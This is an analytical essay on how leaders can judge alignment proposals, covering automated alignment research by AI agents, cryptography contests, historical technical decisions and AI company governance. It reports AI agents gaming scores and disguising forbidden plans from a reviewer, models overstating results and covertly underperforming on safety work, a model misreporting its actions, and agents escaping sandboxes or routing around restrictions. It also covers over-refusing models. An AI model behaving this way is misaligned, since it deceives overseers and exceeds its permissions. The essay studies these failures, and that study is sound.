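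For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, submitted it for scoring and shared the result with the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

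Chen and colleagues designed the score to be hard to cheat. For each of three to five benchmarks, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

Each method's total score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that covered 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on the third got zero, while one that covered half the distance on all three got 50%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid one more benchmark from the agents.

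The agents improved the target models on all ten failures and, by Anthropic's figures, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The leading methods also improved results on the secret benchmarks, and the selected ones still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the trained models did better than the untrained model in Petri, an open-ended audit in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving.

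For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them. When five agents started from five different human ideas, they were all trying similar things within about twenty attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers cost $150 an hour.

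The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas than the 28 participants.

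The result is still impressive, and for failures like these a leader may hardly need anyone's opinion about which proposal is best. But people had to choose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues showed that the results depended heavily on that choice. When they scored a team on a single test of prompt injection, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related test and made the model 12% worse on another. They also scored three teams working on jailbreaks, each on a different benchmark. Every team did well on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

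Some of the highest scores came from methods that made a model refuse almost everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 29%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A leader who saw only the jailbreak score would have chosen a nearly useless model.

Even with several good benchmarks, the method with the top score was not clearly the best choice. Chen and colleagues ranked the valid methods for two failures and audited four from each ranking with Petri, where lower scores mean safer behaviour.

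| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods made the models much safer than the lowest-ranked ones did, but the top-ranked methods were only slightly better than the middle. Eight methods are too few to show why. The small models may have been about as safe as they could become, or they may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks. A company choosing among the better half of these methods could reasonably give more weight to cost or simplicity than to a difference of a few points in safety scores.

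A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

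This rate is low, but it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimized harder for its score might tamper with the scoring or select its evidence.

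In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve this same audit score, while Anthropic's training also had to serve other purposes. The two models may therefore differ more in real use than in their scores.

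Chen and colleagues caution that their benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, that they checked only a few capabilities for damage, and that they did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. The results also may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the dangerous errors. A busy reader might not learn of these limits from the blog version, which has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title covers only "well-characterized" failures, a qualification that matters a great deal to a leader deciding how much alignment work to hand over.

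### AI work that is worse than it looks

AI agents have recently done less well on harder research problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

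Epoch AI could recognise the exaggeration because it had the human method to compare with. A minister reading an AI's proposal for an unsolved problem would have only the write-up, and would need somebody to rerun the experiments. Rerunning them would expose an inflated result, but would not reveal that an accurate result was irrelevant to more powerful systems.

An AI may also do worse work than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks described as making AI more capable, but only about 10% on similar tasks described as safety research. The model did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitoring.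 An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Benchmarks give only partial protection against this, because they can be used to reject a bad method but not to tell whether an agent could have submitted a better one. If every agent held back on the same problem, the best available proposal would be weaker, but the ranking would look normal. A company could check for this by giving its agents matched tasks with different stated purposes, as OpenAI did, or by having agents from several developers and some human researchers work on the same problem.

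### A contest in which everyone attacked

Cryptographers have a long record of choosing designs whose safety nobody can prove outright. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements for the encryption and signature methods that a large quantum computer could break. It received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. NIST published all 69 and invited anyone to attack them. The entrants had the skill to break their rivals' designs and a good reason to try. NIST reduced the field to 26 designs in 2019 and 15 in 2020, chose four in July 2022, and published the first standards in August 2024.

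Several designs failed very late in the contest. Rainbow, a signature method from 2005, was one of seven finalists when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. SIKE, an encryption method based on an idea from 2011, failed even later. NIST kept it in the contest for further study when it announced the four winners. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover a secret key from SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem from 1997 that few people who studied SIKE had thought to apply.

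In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered several designs and often criticised NIST, counted 33 of the 69 designs as broken, meaning that they fell short of the minimum security level. Of the 48 that nobody had broken by the end of the first round, 12 were broken later. Of the 28 that NIST's specialists selected for the second round (counting merged designs separately), 10 were broken.

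The selected designs therefore did no better than the unbroken designs as a whole. This doesn't prove that NIST chose badly, because cryptographers had little reason to keep attacking designs that had left the contest, and some of those may have flaws that nobody will look for. But surviving for a year guarantees little. A quarter of the designs that got through the first round failed within about four years, even though some of the world's best specialists had examined them.

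Developers and governments could copy much of this procedure for alignment. Developers could publish their methods in full, and a government could pay rival teams to attack them, which might make good critiques less rare. The ELK contest was similar, but the organisers did nearly all the attacking themselves.

It would be harder to copy the way cryptographers settle whether an attack has succeeded. Castryck and Decru could recover a secret key, and anyone, even an official who knew none of the mathematics, could check that it was correct. An alignment researcher can give an equivalent demonstration only for failures that current models already show, so for other failures the official still has to choose between experts.

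NIST could also take more than five years to choose because no existing quantum computer could break the old methods. AI companies release new models every few months, and an attack on last year's training method may not apply to this year's.

Cryptographers can limit the damage from a wrong choice. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections, but they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both. When SIKE failed three years later, the conventional method still protected that traffic from ordinary computers. An AI developer can likewise use several safety methods at once. This helps only if the methods do not all fail for the same reason, and a scheming model could be working against all of them.

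## Historical cases of leaders choosing technical proposals they could not judge

The people who ran the cryptography contest understood the mathematics, but presidents, ministers and company heads often have to choose between technical proposals without such knowledge. In some past cases, it later became clear whether they chose well. C. P. Snow, a novelist and civil servant who recruited scientists for the British government during the Second World War, thought it bizarre that a handful of people make life-and-death choices in secret without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Jardine, 2012) describes how Snow illustrated the danger in his 1960 Harvard lectures, *Science and Government*, with a feud between two British scientists who advised on air defence and bombing.

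### Radar in Britain

In 1934 Britain had no reliable way to detect approaching bombers. In that year's air exercises, well over half the bombers reached their targets unopposed, although the defenders knew the routes in advance. The army was trying to pick up engine noise with huge concrete mirrors, but the rattle of a passing milk cart ruined a test that Air Ministry officials had come to watch. According to Purbeck Radar, a museum trust's website, this failure alarmed an official named A. P. Rowe, who collected the ministry's files on air defence and warned that Britain would lose a major war unless somebody found something new. The ministry then set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard.

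One popular idea was a death ray. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, passed the question to his colleague A. F. Wilkins. Wilkins calculated that no such weapon was possible, but that radio waves reflected from an aircraft should be detectable at a useful distance. The committee heard this at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, and soon wanted £10,000 to develop radio detection.

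The money depended on Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research. He was interested but insisted on a simple practical demonstration first. On 26 February Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe met in a field near Daventry, where the BBC had a powerful transmitter. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes the set-up as two aerials, a receiver in a van and an old Heyford bomber flying back and forth. The receiver detected the aircraft at up to eight miles, and Dowding released the money. According to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*, four scientists had moved to a site on the Suffolk coast by 13 May. By July they could detect aircraft at 40 miles.

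The demonstration came 29 days after the committee's first meeting and tested the claim that everything else depended on. It did not show that radar could defend a country, so Tizard had the air force practise guiding fighters from the ground. He concluded that this would work against mass raids by day but not against scattered attackers at night, and he pressed for a radar set small enough to fit in a fighter years before the night raids began.

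The main objections came from Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, who joined the committee later in 1935. He wanted higher priority for his own ideas, especially small mines hung from parachutes in the bombers' path. He complained to Churchill, who was out of office but sat on a more senior committee. In a letter reproduced in *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard told Lindemann that "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress". Three members resigned. The *Catalogue of the papers of Frederick Alexander Lindemann* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981) records that the air minister, Lord Swinton, announced on 3 September 1936 that the committee was dissolved, and on 2 November that it had been re-formed without Lindemann.

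Swinton was not a scientist, but he had some evidence to judge by. The first full-scale radar station had started work that August, while Lindemann was still commenting on experiments with small aerial mines in May 1939. The final evidence came in the summer of 1940, more than five years after the Daventry test, when radar helped the air force defeat the German bombing campaign.

In Snow's account, Lindemann failed to see the importance of radar, and Britain would never have developed it if Churchill had come to power sooner. The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann* reports that Watson-Watt called this "nonsense" and insisted that Lindemann had always supported radar. According to the Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow later conceded that Lindemann may have seen its importance from the start, but maintained that Lindemann had nearly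 wrecked it by putting his own gadgets first. The historian Kevin Ruane (2022) agrees that Lindemann backed radar in the 1930s, while the Churchill Archive describes him and Churchill as lukewarm at first. American Heritage's *Whose Radar?*, a reader's letter, objects to the opposite exaggeration, that radar was Lindemann's great mission.

These accounts are mostly consistent if the quarrel was about priorities. That makes the case more relevant to alignment, because a company's safety researchers may all agree that a method deserves some funding but disagree about whether it should come first.

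Snow's better argument was about Churchill's time as prime minister, when Lindemann was the only scientist he really listened to. In 1942 Lindemann estimated how many German houses British bombers could destroy. Tizard thought the figure five times too high, but Churchill backed the bombing campaign. Snow reported that the survey after the war found the estimate ten times too high. Churchill had also turned down an American offer of a joint atomic project in 1941 on Lindemann's advice. Ruane notes that most other government scientists thought Lindemann too optimistic about Britain's chances of succeeding alone.

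Replacing Lindemann with Tizard would not have solved this. Lindemann's statistical work revealed that British raids in 1941–42 were less than a third as effective as the Air Ministry claimed. In June 1940, Tizard doubted reports that German bombers were navigating by radio beam, but Lindemann took them seriously and was right. Snow concluded that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again", however wise that scientist might be.

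### Perón's fusion reactor

In August 1948 Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, told Argentina's president, Juan Perón, that he could generate power by controlled nuclear fusion, the process that heats the sun, which nobody had come close to doing. Perón, an army officer, funded him largely because Kurt Tank, a German aircraft designer then working in Argentina, recommended him. Tank had designed some of the best fighters of World War II, but this did not qualify him to judge a fusion reactor.

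Richter got a guarded laboratory on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake. *Argentina Atomic Power* gives 16 February 1951 as the date of the supposed first reaction, and Perón announced it on 24 March. In the weeks between, one of Richter's technicians reportedly suspected that the key measurement came from a photographic plate that had tilted in its holder. Richter refused to repeat the experiment and had the apparatus taken apart to build a new one.

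Physicists abroad mostly disbelieved the announcement, but Richter had published nothing for them to check. In Argentina, Colonel Enrique González, who was in charge of the project, grew worried about the lack of results. According to Puglisi, González consulted the physicist Enrique Gaviola and then appointed a commission, whose members expressed great doubts. González resigned after a bitter argument with Richter, and a naval officer who had been Perón's aide replaced González in 1952.

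That September another commission visited the island, with some of the same members and a young physicist called José Antonio Balseiro, whom the government had called back from England. They brought their own radiation detectors, which found no sign of a nuclear reaction when Richter ran his reactor. Balseiro pointed out that Richter's electric arc could reach perhaps 100,000 degrees, but fusion needs tens of millions. The government closed the project within about three months. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) repeated an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter.

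The decisive visit took a few days, but it came four years after Perón first met Richter and almost eighteen months after the announcement. Until then, everything Perón knew about the reactor's performance came from Richter, who had built it.

The project did have some benefits. Argentina's real nuclear research grew out of the affair, and Balseiro founded a physics institute nearby in 1955. The announcement also prompted the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to think about how fusion might be done. According to ITER's *Proyecto Huemul*, he proposed holding the hot gas in a "magnetic bottle" and had a first machine ready in the autumn of 1953.

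### The oil-sniffing aircraft

In 1976 two inventors offered the French state oil company, Elf, a machine that could supposedly detect oil fields from the air. Aldo Bonassoli was an Italian who had repaired televisions, and Alain de Villegas was a Belgian count. Oil prices had quadrupled a few years before, so a working machine would have been very valuable, and it might also have detected submarines. Elf's chief executive, Pierre Guillaumat, signed a secret contract that May, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing approved.

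Guillaumat relied partly on distinguished go-betweens, including the former prime minister Antoine Pinay, and partly on test flights. When the aircraft flew over known oil fields, the machine's screen showed oil in the right places. This impressed Elf, but anyone with a map of the fields could have arranged it. The inventors would not let engineers open the machine, and secrecy kept most of the company's specialists away from it, so hardly anyone was in a position to object. Wells drilled where the machine indicated oil found nothing, but the inventors always had an explanation, and Elf renewed the arrangement in 1978.

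In May 1979 André Giraud, the industry minister and an engineer, asked Jules Horowitz of the French atomic energy commission to examine the machine. Bonassoli claimed it could show objects behind a wall and offered to demonstrate it with a ruler. Horowitz bent the ruler without telling him, but the screen showed a straight one.

Horowitz could test the machine without knowing how it was supposed to work. He only had to choose a fact that the inventors could not know in advance and that the machine, if genuine, would reveal. In a blind test like this, if the examiner picks one of eight shapes at random, a fake has a one in eight chance of showing the right one. Its chance of being right in three rounds out of three is 1 in 512. A flight over a known oil field is a much weaker test because a fake can pass it every time.

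The fraud lasted three years and cost Elf hundreds of millions of francs. Elf then kept it secret for more than three years, until a newspaper exposed it in December 1983. The prime minister's office then published a white paper, *Livre blanc sur l'affaire dite des "avions renifleurs"* (1984).

### Scurvy and the loss of a remedy

A leader can also fail by ignoring a correct proposal, or by adopting one and then losing it. The Royal Navy did both with the cure for scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency that killed huge numbers of sailors. On one ship in Lord Anson's voyage around the world in the 1740s, scurvy killed at least 380 of the 510 men.

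Lemon juice was already an old remedy for scurvy by the 1740s. *Early investigations of scurvy and the antiscorbutic vitamin* describes a fleet of four ships that left England in about 1600. Three ships lost 105 men to scurvy, while the crew of the fourth, who received lemon juice every day, stayed healthy. On 20 May 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon, began a trial that divided twelve patients among six treatments, including cider, vinegar and sea water. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. Lind published the result in 1753.

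The Admiralty and its medical board made the decision. In 1754 the board rejected a proposal to supply sailors with fruit juice. The medical historian Ulrich Tröhler, writing for the James Lind Library, thinks it did not act unreasonably for the first thirty years. The board was receiving many suggestions about scurvy, and Lind's treatise was one of many. Lind also recommended vegetables that probably did nothing. To make the juice keep on long voyages, he advised heating it for hours to concentrate it, which destroyed much of the vitamin C. Later trials of the concentrate disappointed, which gave the board some evidence against a correct remedy.

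The navy preferred malt as a remedy for scurvy because it was cheap and easy to store. James Cook, who had lost remarkably few men on his voyages, spoke well of malt, and Sir John Pringle, president of the Royal Society and a royal physician, supported him. Cook's crews probably owed their health to fresh vegetables and good management. But Cook and Pringle had far more prestige than Lind, who by 1772 was writing about malt so cautiously that readers could think he supported it.

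Naval surgeons who did object lacked figures to support them until the American War of Independence, when some of them kept records of whole fleets. These records suggested that the usual treatments were largely useless. Then a fleet carrying lemon juice preserved in alcohol reached Madras after nineteen weeks at sea without scurvy. Tröhler dates this voyage to 1793, though other accounts give 1794. Gilbert Blane, who had joined the medical board, used the voyage to persuade the Admiralty to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, 48 years after Lind's trial. The juice worked so well that the naval hospital at Haslar received only two cases of scurvy in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

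But nobody knew why it worked. Many doctors thought the acid was responsible, although Lind had found that vinegar and sulphuric acid did not cure the disease. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that crystals of citric acid were as good as the freshest fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so either the crystals were impure or his patients got better for some other reason.

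In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* explains that limes were thought better because they seemed more acidic, but they contain much less vitamin C, and the juice had often lost some of that through exposure to air. Hardly anybody noticed for years, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors got fresh food in port before scurvy could develop.

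Polar expeditions could not stop at ports for fresh food. The *Investigator*, which went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, had almost no scurvy for two years. The *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which went in 1875 with lime juice, suffered badly from it after one winter. Some doctors began to doubt that citrus juice worked at all, rather than blaming the limes. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical journal article, asked whether the juice was a mere fetish and favoured a new theory that tainted food caused scurvy. It cited an experiment in which monkeys stayed well on meat from freshly opened tins but fell ill on meat from tins opened days before. A daily apple or banana only made the illness milder. The article admitted that a few dozen experiments could not settle such an important question.

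Leaders acted on the new theory that tainted food caused scurvy. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* describes how much Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04 worried about the disease, which people associated with dirt and depression. The expedition's doctor inspected the tinned food for taint, but scurvy still broke out. Proper experiments became possible only in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers found that guinea pigs also get scurvy. By 1918, such experiments had shown how weak lime juice was against the disease, about fifty years after the navy adopted it. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932.

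An AI developer could lose a working method in the same way. Suppose a training method makes models honest because of some unusual data, but engineers credit the reward system. A later team keeps the reward system and buys cheaper data. If the new models behave well in ordinary use, nobody may notice the loss until someone gives one of them an unusually long or dangerous task.

### The night before Challenger

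On 27 January 1986 NASA proposed to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning in freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal. They advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

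Several layers of managers shared the decision. NASA officials in Alabama challenged the advice not to launch, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then approved the launch. The NASA officials who gave the final permission never heard that the engineers had objected. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

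The managers relied on past success. O-rings had come back damaged from several flights, but every shuttle had returned safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette in an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that, if management's figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

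NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the *Challenger* disaster. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of such a run was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The safety record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. The loss of the next flight favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole programme, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

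Better evidence was available the night before the Challenger launch, but nobody presented it well. The engineers could not prove that cold caused the O-ring damage, and one of the worst cases had occurred on a warm day. The discussion left out the flights with undamaged O-rings. The commission later compared all 24 flights and found damage on all 4 of the coldest but only 3 of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results, but a manager could have understood the comparison in a minute.

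Two weeks after the accident, at a televised hearing, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it in iced water, and it did not spring back when he released it. Boisjoly had done more careful tests in 1985 and had warned in writing that July of a possible catastrophe. The accident revealed the managers' error about half a day after their decision, but some of the company's engineers had known about the danger for months.

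### Which features went with a correct choice

The table compares the five cases on the features that seem most likely to have mattered.

| Case | Who designed the test that settled it | How far objections got | Who was kept out by secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | The inventors, because Dowding demanded one | To the air minister | Foreign powers |
| Huemul | Visiting physicists | To the project's head, who resigned | Nearly all physicists |
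| Oil-sniffing aircraft | A physicist from outside Elf | Hardly anywhere | Most of Elf's own specialists |
| Scurvy | Lind, then surgeons who kept fleet records | To the medical board, among many rival claims | Nobody |
| *Challenger* | Nobody before the launch | To one level below the final decision | Nobody by design |

An early physical test helped with radar, but early tests were not enough in other cases. Elf had test flights from the start, and Lind did his experiment half a century before the navy acted on it. A test helps a leader to the extent that a wrong proposal would fail it and he can see the result for himself. The radar test, which picked up an echo from an aircraft, met both conditions. Lind's trial met only the first, because the Admiralty had to take his word for what happened to twelve patients on one ship.

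Outsiders designed the tests that exposed both false inventions. Radar did not need an outside test because Watson-Watt and Wilkins were honest and competent, but Dowding could not have been sure of that beforehand. An outside examiner costs little and can protect a leader who cannot tell whether an inventor is honest and competent.

Researchers can set a blind test for some alignment methods. They can secretly train a model to have a hidden aim, mix it with normal models, and ask the developers of an inspection method to pick it out. A minister could understand the score. But a method that passes might still miss aims that arose by accident, because planted aims may be easier to find, as planted flaws were in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Horowitz did not have this problem, because a bent ruler is much like any other object.

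The evidence on whether channels for dissent help is more mixed. The Thiokol engineers needed a way to reach the people who made the final decision, as employees of an AI company might. But Lindemann had excellent access to powerful people and used it to press for worse ideas. Swinton ended that dispute by removing him, which turned out well, but Perón could have thought he was doing the same thing when he kept Richter and let González go. A leader who hears an objection still needs some way to find out whether it is right.

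Who has the burden of proof also matters when an objection remains unresolved. Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Dowding kept the burden of proof on the proposal and paid nothing until it had passed its test. A leader can set this rule without technical knowledge.

Secrecy did harm mainly when it excluded competent critics. Britain hid radar from Germany, but Tizard's committee could see all the results and question the people who produced them. Richter and the oil inventors hid their machines from anyone who might have understood them. AI companies have good reasons to keep some methods from competitors and criminals, but those reasons don't apply to a few outside specialists who have agreed to confidentiality. The scurvy case shows that openness alone is not enough, since Lind's book was on sale for 42 years while the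 navy preferred other remedies.

Five chosen cases cannot prove that any of these features causes good decisions. Radar is the only one in which leaders quickly adopted a correct proposal, so anything peculiar to Dowding or Tizard could be mistaken for a cause of that success. People also tell these stories because they are dramatic, and forget most of the dull cases. For example, Lindemann's papers contain folders of letters from members of the public offering inventions for use against Germany, some of which Churchill had forwarded to him for advice. Presumably most of the ideas were bad and Lindemann rightly rejected them. To learn how often an outside test or an early demonstration leads to the right choice, researchers would need a list of proposals drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

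Recovering from a wrong choice may also be harder for alignment than it was in these cases. Perón lost some money, Elf drilled some dry wells, and the navy kept sending out ships until the records were clear. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint and flew again in 1988, though it lost *Columbia* in 2003 after managers again played down engineers' worries about a kind of damage seen on earlier flights. In each case somebody was left to discover the mistake and correct it. A wrong alignment proposal may pass every test until a company deploys a misaligned system that people cannot switch off, when it may be too late to correct the mistake.

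## How AI companies and governments make these decisions now

As of December 2026, no developer has a complete solution to alignment, so no board or minister has had to choose between rival ones. Leaders now decide whether to keep training a model, let employees use it, or release it, based on test results and reports that estimate its risk. These decisions are easier than choosing an alignment solution, because leaders usually have one model to judge, an earlier model to compare it with, and the option of saying no. But the same people would probably make the harder choice if it arose, so their recent record is relevant.

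### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments, may check the decision. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees it.

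The move from research to use by employees may be the most dangerous step. A model in research works in an isolated environment without internet access. Once employees start using it, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before that step, OpenAI tests how well aligned the model is and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding sessions. For its Astra model, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. But it lists outside testing as a step before public release, and only for the most capable models, so nearly everyone who judges whether a model is ready for internal use works for the company.

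OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is not an AI researcher. But under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a board committee can halt a release. The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had studied ways of breaking models' safeguards. OpenAI therefore had at least one person who could both follow the technical argument and overrule management.

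At Anthropic, alignment researchers write the risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Two other employees reviewed it, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. One of the internal reviewers, Evan Hubinger, argued publicly that alignment was still a hard, unsolved problem, so the company did not pick only optimists. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a designated officer made the final decision. Amodei is an AI researcher and one of the three people who proposed debate as a safety method.

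Google DeepMind is one of nine developers whose safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example at hacking, that require stronger safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils reviewed the plan for dealing with a model that had reached a threshold. Shane Legg, a co-founder who has worked on general-purpose AI for two decades, led the council on the most advanced systems.

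| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the safety argument | Safety staff | Alignment researchers | Safety staff |
| Reviews it | Safety Advisory Group, with outside testers for the most capable models | Other employees, and METR for some reports | Internal councils |
| Decides | Management | Chief executive and a designated officer (2025) | Internal councils and management (2025) |
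| Can overrule | Board committee | Board | Google's management |
| Technical knowledge of those in charge | Mixed, with an expert chairing the board committee in 2025 | High | High |

The leaders of these companies know more about AI than the ministers and judges in earlier examples. The main weakness in their decisions is that almost everyone who prepares, reviews or decides on the safety argument works for the company that wants to release the model. Technical knowledge does not remove the bias this creates, and it may help a leader think of reasons to dismiss a worrying result.

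A rule fixed in advance can limit such reasoning, but companies have been making their rules more flexible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI still promises to slow or stop if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, but its managers decide what is unacceptable. Nobody can write good rules for systems that don't exist yet, so flexibility is valuable when leaders judge well. But it is dangerous when they judge badly, and they may not know whether their judgment is good.

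### Why OpenAI shelved a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse at telling users honestly what it had and had not done, which it did not always do. It had also become worse at asking permission before going ahead, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe both inside the company and for users.

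By this account, the leaders acted on internal tests that compared the model with the one before it. The problems were easy to understand, since anyone can see why a dishonest assistant is a bad product. The leaders did not have to settle any dispute about how a far more capable system would behave. They also acted shortly after an incident in July, when one of OpenAI's research models escaped from its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

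Shelving the model was also a fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*, so customers waited only weeks. The decision is still evidence that AI companies sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if one model after another had the same fault while a competitor's products kept improving.

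The tests worked because the model misbehaved during them. A model that was equally dishonest but better at recognising tests might have passed. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. So when a new model passes tests that an earlier one failed, a leader should ask what changed in the training. If engineers trained the new model on situations much like the tests, its higher score is weaker evidence that it is safer.

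OpenAI can also stop work on a model before deciding whether to release it. On 20 September, one of its agents was doing a training task that involved searching for information. It used a fault in the DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the task kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

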